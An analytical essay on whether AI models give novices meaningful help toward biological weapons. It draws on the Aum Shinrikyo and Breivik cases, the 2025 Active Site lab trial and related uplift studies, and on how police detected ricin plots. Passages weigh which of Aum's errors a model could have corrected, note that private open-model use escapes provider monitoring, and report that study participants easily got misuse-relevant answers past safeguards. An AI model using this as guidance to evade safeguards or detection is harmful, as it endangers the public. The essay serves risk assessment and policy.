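Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, thinks the difficulty goes well beyond one cult's incompetence. Her article *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* disputes that each new technology puts biological weapons within reach of untrained people. She writes that analysts have predicted this about one innovation after another since the 1980s, and that they overrate written knowledge and underrate tacit knowledge.

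Her main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon. Scientists at an institute in Russia designed it and sent samples and detailed protocols to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff could not make the weapon from the documents. A team from the institute had to come and work beside them to fill the gaps in their knowledge, and the staff then spent three more years adapting the process to local equipment and conditions. The transfer took five years, and the result differed from the original design.

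Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that tacit knowledge is held by people, teams and organisations. Scientists build up personal skill over years and may not notice some of the habits that make their experiments work, so newcomers have to learn those habits by working alongside them. A team knows more than its members know separately, and much of that knowledge is lost when the team breaks up. An organisation's routines can help people learn from one another or prevent it. No one person can hold all this knowledge, and secret programmes tend to adopt management that hinders learning, as Aum did.

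She concludes that a model's step-by-step instructions are only more written information. A novice cannot tell when they contain a serious error, and even correct instructions need adjusting to the equipment and conditions at hand. She also concludes that most threat assessments consider only whether a model could help somebody design or obtain a dangerous microbe. A weapon also requires production, storage and delivery, each with its own skills, and all the stages have to work together.

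Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) agree that skill in handling microbes is a greater barrier than getting materials. They add that if biological weapons were simple to make, more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded. This argument is weak for terrorists, because few have tried, but stronger for governments, some of which put great effort into such weapons and still had serious difficulty.

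Stepnogorsk is an imperfect guide to a small attack. Its staff had to reproduce a military product on an industrial scale, while a terrorist might settle for something much cruder. The staff also eventually succeeded despite lacking tacit knowledge, though they had the designers' help. In chemistry, at least, a trained person can make a lot of progress from written sources without a mentor, as Tsuchiya's month of work shows.

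The barrier may also weaken. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a test of AI models' knowledge that could help someone make weapons. In response to the objection that knowledge is not the real bottleneck, it argues that automation and outsourcing may reduce the need for one's own equipment and skill, and that some knowledge helps people get around other obstacles. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera considers the barrier real today and compares laboratory biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn from someone who already does it. But even the most skeptical biosecurity experts Olvera interviewed expected general-purpose laboratory robots to eventually make such expertise easier to transfer.

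### The Oslo bomber as a counterexample

In a December 2025 RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey divide tacit knowledge into separate abilities, many of which they think a model can put into words. Breivik is their main historical example. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post that summarises their paper, he used online sources to carry out difficult chemical work and build a working bomb. He noted that following instructions was not enough, and that he had to choose between alternatives, work around practical limits and deal with one unexpected problem after another. He also wrote down the kind of advice a teacher might give an apprentice, such as not starting a dangerous stage when tired.

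These notes support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on one point and Brent and McKelvey on another. Breivik needed skill that he could not learn from his sources, but he acquired it alone, through practice. His case therefore refutes the claim that demanding technical work always requires a mentor, but it does not show that a novice can do such work without practice.

Brent and McKelvey also chose a successful attack as their example. Breivik's case proves that a determined novice can build a bomb, but we can't estimate how often such novices succeed without knowing how many tried, and most who gave up or failed early left no record. Breivik was also unusually persistent, so his chance of success was probably far higher than the average angry loner's.

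Breivik's case also complicates the argument about AI, because he succeeded without it. If a determined novice could learn what he needed from the internet of 2011, that supports the objection that the danger existed before AI. To establish a marginal risk, Brent and McKelvey need to show that models add something to the texts he already had. Most plausibly, models would help users with their specific problems, which would save weeks of searching and keep less patient people from giving up. Breivik's success cannot show how large that effect would be, but a 2025 laboratory trial with novices tried to measure it directly.

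Their other evidence comes from conversations with three models released in 2024, including Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had published. They judged that all three gave accurate guidance for producing live poliovirus in a laboratory, and concluded that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. The models could put a good deal of expert advice into words, but conversations alone cannot show whether a novice could act on it, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disputes.

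Part of the dispute is about definitions. If tacit knowledge stops being tacit once someone expresses it, then every useful tip from a model counts as explicit knowledge. One side can then say that the barrier has shrunk, while the other says that the truly tacit part remains. However the knowledge is classified, the decision to publish a model should depend on whether more people can complete the work with its help.

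### Whether explosives are a fair guide to biology

Brent and McKelvey claim that Breivik's chemistry was easily more complex than the laboratory work that animal viruses require. Even if they are right, complexity is only part of the difficulty. As a rule of thumb, Danzig and colleagues estimate that makers of conventional bombs need days, makers of chemical weapons need weeks and makers of biological weapons need months. Chemicals are fairly predictable, and a chemist can check the strength of a nerve agent in about an hour. Microbes can die, change or lose out to contaminating organisms, and finding out whether they are still dangerous usually takes much longer. This makes it harder for people teaching themselves to notice their mistakes and learn from them.

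Aum's chemical and biological programmes are roughly comparable because they shared the same leader, money, secrecy and haste, yet the chemical programme produced a nerve agent and the biological one produced nothing harmful. Expertise also differed, since Tsuchiya was a talented chemist and Endo was working outside his field. Danzig and colleagues accept that this mattered but think that more general differences between chemistry and biology mattered more. Two programmes are too few to separate these explanations with much confidence.

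Breivik never moved from explosives to biological weapons. Bleek notes that Breivik's manifesto recommended anthrax as a weapon, but no evidence has emerged that he had the bacterium or could have used it. His bomb killed eight people, and he then shot dead 69 at a youth camp on the island of Utøya. The bomb took more technical learning than any other part of his plan but killed far fewer people than the guns did, which fits the skeptics' point that killers have simpler methods available.

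The comparison with Aum may also make biology look too hard. A reader of Olvera's article who had worked with DNA thought it exaggerated the skill involved, saying that most of the routine tasks need only basic coordination and first-year chemistry, and called Aum a case of "freakish incompetence". Aum also chose weapons that do not normally spread from person to person, so it had to produce them in bulk and spray them over its victims. Those stages would matter less with a contagious disease, though the attacker would still have to produce it and survive the work.

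Explosives are a fair guide to how far a determined person can get without a teacher, but a poor guide to how quickly he would notice and correct mistakes with living material. Breivik's success in building a bomb should make us less confident that novices will always fail at biology, though it is not good evidence that they would succeed.

### What a competent adviser could have changed

A very capable AI model might come close to being a patient expert who answers every question but never enters the laboratory. The table sorts Aum's main errors by whether such an adviser could have corrected them.

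| Error | Main cause | Could an adviser have corrected it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-producing liquids that nobody had shown to be harmful | Haste and misread tests | Mostly. An adviser could have told them that the product was probably useless, though not made it work |
| Assigning bacteria to a virologist | Secrecy and missing skill | Partly. Advice could have filled gaps in Endo's reading but not replaced practice |
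| Enlarging a laboratory process without industrial experience | Missing skill | Partly. Better plans were possible, but the cult still had to build and run the plant |
| Using sprayers that broke down | Missing skill and reliance on homemade equipment | Partly |
| Driving a truck that a member had said would catch fire | Rank | Probably not. Murai had already heard the right advice |
| Attacking the subway two days after planning it | The approaching police raid | No |

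Advice would have helped Aum most with diagnosing its failures. The cult spent years on products that didn't work, partly because nobody could say what was wrong with them. This complicates 1a3orn's blocker principle, the demand for evidence that missing information is what stops attackers. Aum had enough published information but lacked expert judgement about its own results. If "information" includes that judgement, then missing information was part of what stopped Aum, and a good model could supply some of it.

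Correcting one error would probably not have been enough, given how many others Bleek lists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group must get past five independent obstacles and has a 10 per cent chance with each, so its overall chance is 1 in 100,000. An adviser who raises one of the five chances to 50 per cent improves the overall chance only to 1 in 20,000. Raising all five to 50 per cent improves it to about 1 in 32, more than 3,000 times the original figure. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is therefore right that a test of a single stage is a poor guide to the whole risk. Such a test can overstate the danger of a model that helps only with design, but it can also miss most of the danger of a model that helps a little at every stage.

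Aum also could not ask outside specialists for a second opinion without risking exposure. A group running an open model on its own computers could get one without any outsider learning of the project, whereas a closed model's provider could refuse the request or notice a pattern in the requests. This advantage matters more to a secret group than to an ordinary laboratory, which can ask a colleague.

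However, a model's advice helps only people who act on it. Murai ignored the warning about the truck, and Tsuchiya's superiors dismissed his protest. Several members breathed in the anthrax without falling ill and suspected it was harmless, but the cult kept spraying it. Better advice would probably have made Aum's chemical attacks deadlier, because Tsuchiya already had the basic skill. It would have been less likely to save the biological programme, which also needed experienced laboratory workers and a patient leader. A smaller, more disciplined group with some laboratory experience and nobody like Asahara in charge would have more to gain from the same model.

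## The 2025 laboratory trial of AI help for novices

Aum Shinrikyo and Breivik worked without AI, so their cases give only indirect evidence of what a capable model would have added. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried to measure how much AI helps novices with laboratory work. It brought 153 novices into a laboratory for eight weeks and gave about half of them leading AI models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. Four people with AI completed the main steps of making a harmless virus, compared with five without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial as the largest and longest of its kind.

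AI models were already doing very well on written tests. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. One of the people who ran the trial, writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, explains that it was still unclear whether novices could use such answers to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. Anyone who thinks tacit knowledge is the main barrier would expect novices to gain little.

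### How the trial worked

Active Site recruited people from the Boston area, 81 per cent of them undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. After the participants received safety training and four hours of instruction in using AI, an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. They worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions, for hourly pay and a completion bonus.

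The internet group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific papers, but the network blocked AI tools. The AI group could use the same sources plus the frontier models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and the Gemini 2.5 series. It also got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out in August. Nobody in either group could ask another person for technical help. This is the comparison that 1a3orn's substitution principle requires, because it measures what AI adds to sources people already have.

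The models were closed but ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters companies use to block dangerous requests and answers. The AI group's access therefore resembled what a person would get from an open-weight model of the same ability.

Participants had five tasks: measuring tiny volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus made up the "core sequence", a model of how a laboratory builds a virus from its known genetic code. Hong and colleagues chose harmless materials and kept the tasks biologically separate so that nobody could combine the products into something dangerous.

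The instructions stated only the goals, so participants had to work out their own methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, completion of the core sequence, before the trial began, so they could not pick a more striking one afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped to fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

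### What the novices managed

In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent. The table gives the risk ratio for each outcome, the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's, so a ratio above 1 means the AI group did better.

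| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence (main measure) | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| Measuring liquids | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
| Growing cells | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Producing the virus | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, because every interval includes 1, which means no effect. The result for growing cells came close, and it was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7 per cent against 62.5 per cent). But that comparison excludes people who dropped out, and Hong and colleagues made several comparisons without adjusting for the greater chance that one would look significant by luck.

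The AI group also got further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and each step except the last one in assembling DNA was completed by a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI. People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. These gains might have led to more completed tasks in a longer trial, or they might have disappeared at the hardest steps.

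In the DNA assembly task, people with AI first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no quicker to request the right ones, because the models often gave them wrong genetic sequences and recommended unsuitable materials. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong" (Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*).

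The AI group's belief that the models were helping fell between the second and eighth weeks, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because videos can show hand movements that text can only describe. Participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

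In the internet group, five people with almost no training completed the core sequence without AI or a teacher, and 42 of the 76 grew cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. So a lack of tacit knowledge is less of a barrier to some laboratory work than the people who most emphasize it suggest. But these results also support the objection that the danger existed before AI, since the internet was enough for these people.

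### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

Newspapers could correctly report that AI gave novices no significant help even if Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* was also correct to describe "a positive trend". A result is statistically significant when chance alone would seldom produce a difference at least as large. A result that is not significant may mean that there is no effect, or that the trial was too small to detect one.

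So few people finished the core sequence that one or two more successes in the AI group could have changed the result. With one more success, the risk ratio would have been 0.99 instead of 0.79. With two more, it would have been 1.18, and AI would have appeared helpful. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible, roughly speaking, with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

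Hong and colleagues had expected many more participants to succeed. Their pilot work suggested that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would complete the core sequence, and a trial of 150 people would probably have detected a gap that wide. Outside experts and experienced forecasters were more cautious, but still predicted 12 and 27 per cent respectively. The work proved much harder than any of them had expected.

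With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6 per cent to about 12 per cent. By a standard calculation, a trial would need around 440 people in each group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a single statistical model. It estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and gave an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helps at all. (The core sequence has the same upper limit by coincidence.) They chose this analysis after the trial, and it assumes that results on one task are informative about the others, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they registered beforehand. Even so, 1.4 is a better guess than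 no effect or a large one.

The upper limit helps the skeptics because it suggests that mid-2025 models probably did not make novices three or more times as likely to succeed at an average laboratory task. Amodei reported a doubling or tripling. The trial is consistent with a doubling, but a tripling looks unlikely for this kind of hands-on work, though Anthropic may have measured something else.

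Small gains at each stage could still multiply, and three independent gains of 1.4 times would almost triple the chance of finishing. The trial showed no sign of this, since the estimated gain for the core sequence in the combined model was only 1.3 times. But participants attempted the stages as separate exercises, so the trial is a weak test of how gains build up when each stage depends on the one before.

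### The distance between the trial and an attack

Active Site's participants did not have to obtain materials, set up equipment, pay for anything or hide what they were doing. Hong and colleagues also simplified the DNA task, did not ask anyone to join the stages into one project, and did not test anything that an attacker would have to do after making a virus. The share of novices who could carry out an attack, with or without AI, would therefore be far lower than the trial's 5 per cent success rate.

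These omissions are weaker evidence about how much AI would raise that figure. A model might help more with planning and organisation than with handling cells, or it might be no help to someone who cannot get the equipment. The trial provides no evidence for either possibility.

Other features of the trial may have made AI look less useful than it would be to an attacker. Participants had 156 hours in the laboratory and could not study between sessions, whereas Aum's members kept trying for five years. An attacker could also spend months learning to question a model and check its answers. The trial's four hours of instruction may not have been enough, and 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work.

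The trial included no motivated attackers or experienced scientists. Most participants were capable students early in their careers. Those who took a reasoning test scored about 115, where the average is 100, and people with higher scores were more likely to succeed at growing cells. The participants may have been more able than the disturbed loner of average ability whom Amodei has in mind, though probably less determined than the few loners who would persist. The trial cannot show how much AI would help people who are already skilled.

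A trial of this size could not detect the very small chances that tail-risk arguments depend on. If AI raised a novice's chance of a successful attack from zero to 1 in 10,000, a study with 77 people in the AI group would almost certainly record no successes. So researchers have to measure easier intermediate tasks and judge what the results imply for attacks.

Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters predicted the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. They evidently expected much of the laboratory gain not to carry over into outbreaks. This is an opinion about a hypothetical result, but it shows that even people who take the risk seriously don't assume it rises in proportion to laboratory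 skill.

### Larger gains on a computer

In the same month as the Active Site results, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reported a much larger effect on work done at a computer. They gave 57 novices questions and problems from eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, some of which required programming. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The 95 per cent interval, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

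Four of the task sets also had scores from experts working without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three. That does not make the novices equal to experts, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time, up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Some novices had experience testing AI models, and a few found test questions and answers online, though Zhang and colleagues ended the worst-affected test early. None of this seems likely to account for a fourfold difference.

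A large ratio can also start from a low score. On a test of 322 virology troubleshooting questions, experts averaged 22 per cent and novices with AI scored 28 per cent, according to the Hindustan Times. The latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent on their own. Part of the gap is explained by these models being newer than the ones the novices used. But Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often did better than the novices they were helping. The novices were failing to get the best answers from the models, or getting them and not using them.

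This may partly explain why high test scores did not carry over to Active Site's laboratory. A test question is a clear problem written by someone who knows the subject, whereas a novice whose cells are dying may not know what to ask. A novice who gets the right answer still has to act on it. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly concludes from the two studies that AI may help novices much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

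Almost 90 per cent of participants in the online study reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse, despite the models' safeguards. If closed models' safeguards were that easy to get past, publishing the weights would have added less risk than a comparison with a well-guarded model suggests. However, this applies to the models of 2025, and companies have tightened their safeguards since.

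### Smaller and earlier studies

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment, run before Active Site published its results. The participants were ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use ChatGPT o1. The researchers gave them two attempts to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, a task that takes about three days.

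Three of the five people with AI completed all the steps at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Chance could explain this gap. If AI made no difference and the same four people were going to succeed anyway, random assignment would put at least three of them in the AI group about one time in four. After the second attempts, the totals were four with AI and three without. Specialists also helped people who got stuck, which makes the final totals harder to interpret.

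Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that their study was too small to establish an effect, and put more weight on what they saw participants do. In an earlier version of the experiment, a model that could see and speak repeatedly told participants to press a red button that their equipment did not have. The written answers from o1 avoided this mistake but were so long that they slowed people down. The Los Alamos task was easy enough that most people finished it without AI, while Active Site's core sequence was so hard that hardly anyone in either group finished it. A task of intermediate difficulty would show the effect of AI more clearly.

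Older studies asked people only to write plans. In 2024 RAND published a study in which 15 teams wrote plans for biological attacks, some using only the internet and others also using an AI model. RAND found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were, but it used models from the summer of 2023 and had too few teams to detect a modest effect. OpenAI published a study of AI-aided planning in January 2024. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because their models are long out of date and neither tested whether anyone could carry out a plan.

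Amazon has since run a much larger planning study, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). It involved 527 people with little expertise, 139 of whom worked on biological scenarios. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had AI help. Gupta and colleagues found no material improvement from AI help in the biological plans, but they did find one in plans involving radioactive material. They counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale, so the biological result doesn't rule out smaller gains. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are the experts' predictions of how well they would work.

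The Amazon study's results don't fit a simple division between computer work, where AI helps, and laboratory work, where it doesn't. Zhang and colleagues gave people problems with answers that could be marked right or wrong, which suit a model well. An attack plan is longer and more open-ended, and one mistake can ruin it. The studies also used models with different abilities, which may partly explain the contrast.

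### Bad advice or unskilled hands

How well the Active Site trial supports the skeptics' argument depends on why the AI group did no better. More knowledgeable models would help little if participants had good advice but could not carry it out, but they could solve much of the problem if the advice was wrong.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give evidence for the second explanation. SecureBio, the non-profit that created the virology test, and RAND examined the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. In their main example, a model from mid-2025 recommends the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method of joining them, while a model from 2026 gets both right. This fits Hong and colleagues' report that lack of information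 still stopped people in the DNA task, despite what was available on the internet.

A transcript can show that a model made a mistake, but not that the participant would have succeeded with correct advice. The novices might still have failed at a later step, as many did without being given wrong advice. SecureBio also openly criticizes relying on inexperience as a safeguard. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Active Site's results support this claim for growing cells, which most novices managed, but less so for the core sequence, which almost everyone failed.

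A new trial could settle much of this by giving novices models that no longer make the old mistakes, but no independent group appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using models released in 2026. The best available evidence supports the skeptics about the models of mid-2025, at least in that it makes a very large effect on novices' laboratory work unlikely, but it is a poor basis for the irreversible decision to publish a stronger model.

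Trials are also slow compared with the pace of new releases. Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025 and published the results six months later. Romero-Severson and colleagues think it impractical to run such an experiment for every new model. They propose a few large trials to find exactly where AI helps people, followed by cheaper tests of those points that researchers can repeat for each new one.

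## How police detect long-running plots, from Cologne to Gujarat

Unlike Active Site's novices, a terrorist building a weapon has to hide the work, and skeptics count this as another protection. A mass-casualty weapon takes months or years to prepare, and each purchase, recruit, test and message gives somebody a chance to notice. Most of those chances would remain even if a model explained the laboratory work perfectly. The argument depends on interdiction, which means stopping a plot before the attack, usually by arrest or seizure.

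Two suspects, one in Germany and one in India, tried to make a biological weapon at home, and police arrested both before they could use it. Both plots involved ricin, a plant poison that does not spread from person to person, so neither could have started an epidemic.

### The Cologne plot

On 12 June 2018, German police arrested Sief Allah H., a Tunisian living in Cologne with his German wife, and found ricin in the building. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, described him as the first jihadist in the West to produce the poison.

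He had come to official attention exactly six months earlier, when city officials told police that he had reported his passport lost. Police suspected that he wanted to hide evidence of travel to a war zone. He had set out for Syria twice that autumn but got no further than Turkey. In January 2018 his wife accused him of violence during arguments about Islam. Police ordered him out of the flat for at least ten days, but she later withdrew the complaint. The domestic intelligence agency received a tip from the public that he probably sympathised with Islamic State. These reports suggested that he might be an extremist but gave no indication of a weapon.

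Prosecutors said the Tunisian suspect began buying materials for ricin in mid-May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tunisian man allegedly made ricin for German attack, prosecutor says* (2018). A British intelligence agency noticed the purchases and warned its German counterpart. German agencies identified the buyer, tapped his phone and watched him round the clock until his arrest, about four weeks after the first purchases. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, credits American intelligence with the warning instead. It reports that he was sentenced to ten years in prison in 2020 and his wife to eight in 2021.

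The Combating Terrorism Center's article attributes Germany's success in foiling the ricin plot entirely to the flagged purchases. But AP's *Tip from public helped Germany foil ricin attack plot* reported that, according to the head of the domestic intelligence agency, a telephone tip had helped confirm the agency's suspicions. The two accounts are compatible, because a warning about a purchase is easier to act on when the authorities already have a file on the buyer.

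The skeptics can point out that a city office, a wife, a member of the public and a foreign agency all noticed something. But according to prosecutors, Courthouse News reported, the plotter had produced ricin by the end of May, only about two weeks after the first purchases and two weeks before his arrest. Police therefore prevented the attack, but only after he had made the poison. He still had to build a bomb to spread it, which German security officials consider very difficult. That difficulty is also a reason to doubt an estimate, repeated by the Jamestown Foundation, that the bomb could have killed 13,500 people.

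According to prosecutors, one Islamic State contact advised him by message about ricin and another about explosives. A capable open model might have replaced both advisers. But according to published accounts, he was detected through his purchases and behaviour, not those conversations. Taking advice from a model in private would not have hidden those signals, though it might have helped him finish before anyone acted on them.

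Foreign intelligence helped again when German police stopped a later ricin plot in Castrop-Rauxel. The Jamestown Foundation says the case revived a debate about how much Germany relies on American warnings. Much of the protection in these cases came from a few agencies that can monitor online activity across borders, and a country without such allies would be less protected.

### The Gujarat arrests

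On 7 November 2025, after a confidential tip, the Anti-Terrorism Squad of Gujarat, a state in western India, stopped a car driven by Ahmed Mohiyuddin Saiyed, a 35-year-old doctor from Hyderabad. Officers found three pistols, and data on his phone led them to two men from Uttar Pradesh, whom they also arrested. Saiyed had allegedly turned his home and his restaurant into laboratories for making ricin, but an official told ThePrint (*Deadly recipe, unfinished plan*) that he had not finished making it. Investigators did not yet know how pure the ricin was or how he meant to use it. The other two men had scouted possible targets in Delhi, Ahmedabad and Lucknow.

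The authorities probably knew of the accused before the tip. An unnamed senior official told the Deccan Chronicle that national agencies and the Gujarat squad had been aware of them since 2024, through a man the squad had already arrested. If that is right, at least ten months passed between the first suspicion and the arrests, and Saiyed was still able to begin work on the poison.

India's National Investigation Agency took over the case in January 2026. In May it charged all three men before a special court in Ahmedabad, as News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026) reported. The agency alleges that the men conspired to carry out mass poisoning in public places, a much more definite claim than the Gujarat investigators had made in November. No court had tested the allegation when the agency filed the charges.

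Saiyed's handlers were abroad, and the two other men, who did not know him, collected weapons from one place and left them at another for him to pick up. South First reports that officers caught him at a toll plaza with illegal weapons in his car. Someone making only ricin, and working alone, would not have needed the guns, the couriers or the journey to Gujarat, and would have given police fewer chances to find him.

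Two days after the arrests, police in a separate investigation found almost 3,000 kilograms of explosives near Delhi, and a car exploded by the city's Red Fort, killing 12 people. The Gujarat squad found no link to the ricin case. The explosion fits the skeptics' point that simpler weapons are usually deadlier in practice, but it also shows that police can stop one plot while another goes ahead.

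### What police knew about Aum and Breivik

Japanese police had reason to suspect Aum Shinrikyo more than five years before it attacked the Tokyo subway. In November 1989 Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented the families of cult members, vanished with his wife and baby son. Aum members had murdered all three and left a cult badge in the flat, but police treated the case as a disappearance. After the sarin attack in Matsumoto in June 1994, investigators focused on a local man who had called for help when the gas poisoned his wife. The following month villagers near one of Aum's compounds complained of fumes. Police tested the soil and found a chemical that sarin leaves behind, and a national newspaper reported the finding on 1 January 1995.

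The newspaper report probably saved lives, because it led Aum to destroy its purer sarin. The raid planned for March had the opposite effect, because the cult's leaders learned of it and attacked first. Police pressure without arrests can therefore weaken an attack, but it can also hasten one.

Aum had thousands of members, a factory and angry neighbours, so police had warning signs. But they were reluctant to confront a registered religious organisation, and separate regional forces held different parts of the evidence. The skeptics' argument depends on someone understanding such signs and acting in time, and in Aum's case nobody did for five years.

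The Norwegian police had much less information about Anders Breivik, who prepared alone. Months before his attack in July 2011, the security service received a customs list of people who had made small purchases from a foreign supplier. His name was on the list, but the service did not investigate him. An official commission concluded in 2012 that better working methods could have brought him to the service's attention earlier, but found no grounds for saying the service should have prevented the attack.

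A suspicious purchase also exposed Sief Allah H., but German agencies could connect his purchases with a failed journey to Syria and a report of extremism, whereas Norwegian officers had only a name on a list. Most people who buy the same things are harmless, so a purchase is weak evidence without other information about the buyer. Agencies may therefore have little reason to investigate a buyer who has no extremist contacts or earlier trouble with the police.

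### Whether the Las Vegas laboratory was bioterrorism

Scott Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten cites the "Las Vegas biolab incident" as an example of the authorities catching bioterrorists before they released anything. The court record does not support this description.

The FBI's Las Vegas office received a house cleaner's tip about a home in the city on 9 January 2026, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. The FBI raided the home at the end of the month and found refrigerators containing vials of unknown liquids. Ori Solomon, whom the cleaner described as her employer, faced a federal charge of illegally possessing a gun and a state charge of disposing of hazardous waste, The Washington Times (2026) reported. In May federal prosecutors asked the court to dismiss the gun case, giving no reason beyond the interests of justice, according to NBC News Las Vegas' *Feds drop case against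 man arrested in Las Vegas biolab investigation* (2026).

Jia Bei Zhu was an officer of the company that owned the house. He had run an unlicensed laboratory in California, and in May 2026 a jury there convicted him on 12 counts of fraud, distributing faulty medical devices and lying to a regulator. None of the counts concerned terrorism. The U.S. Attorney's Office said that federal health agencies and the FBI had traced the pathogens at his California lab to a failed attempt to make COVID tests, and had found that the pathogens posed no risk to humans. In late October, KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) reported that his sentencing had been delayed again.

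The agencies' finding applies to the California premises and does not explain every vial in Las Vegas. Still, prosecutors had two years of evidence about Zhu's business and charged him with fraud, so the case should not count as a foiled biological attack.

The Zhu case is more useful as evidence about detection, where it counts against the skeptics. Zhu's company had been selling tests since about August 2020, using staff who had previously worked in phone shops, supermarkets and childcare. It kept pathogens and toxins in juice and soda containers. The business was discovered in mid-2022 because a dissatisfied customer sued and obtained a court-ordered inspection. If a careless business with employees and customers could keep such a collection without anyone stopping it, a careful person with a small laboratory and no customers might do so for longer.

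### Kaplan's terror queues

Individual cases cannot show how often police succeed. Edward Kaplan, who studies operations research at Yale, has tried to estimate this with the mathematics of waiting lines. In *Terror Queues* (Kaplan, 2010) he treats plots as customers and undercover agents or informants as the staff who serve them. Unlike ordinary customers, plotters hide, so an agent has to find a plot before working on it, and then stays with it until the arrests. A successful attack corresponds to a customer who leaves before being served.

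Kaplan's main example uses invented numbers. Plotters begin 100 plots a year, and each plot would take a year on average if nobody interfered. The government has 30 agents. Each free agent finds any given plot at a rate of 0.1 a year, and each detected plot keeps one agent busy for three months. In the long run, about 15 agents are free at a time. Together they detect each plot at a rate of 1.5 a year, while plotters complete it at a rate of 1 a year, so agents stop 60 per cent of plots.

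In this model, the share of plots stopped also depends on how many there are. If plotters begin 200 a year instead of 100 and nothing else changes, only about eight agents are free and the share stopped falls to 44 per cent. Successful attacks rise from 40 a year to about 112, almost three times as many. Biological plots are far too rare to overwhelm the police by themselves, but the same agents also have to deal with every other kind of plot that an AI model might encourage.

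False leads also take up agents' time. Kaplan's slides *Terror Queues* (2026) quote an official audit which found that the FBI recorded about 108,000 potential terrorist threats between July 2004 and November 2007. The overwhelming majority had no connection with terrorism. His 2010 article of the same title illustrates the effect with suicide bombings in Israel, where official figures for 2000 to 2007 imply that the security services stopped about 78 per cent of them. If there were 50 undercover teams and nine out of ten plots they investigated were fake, about 37 teams would be pursuing fake plots at any time. Kaplan chose the number of teams and the share of fake plots for illustration because the real figures are secret.

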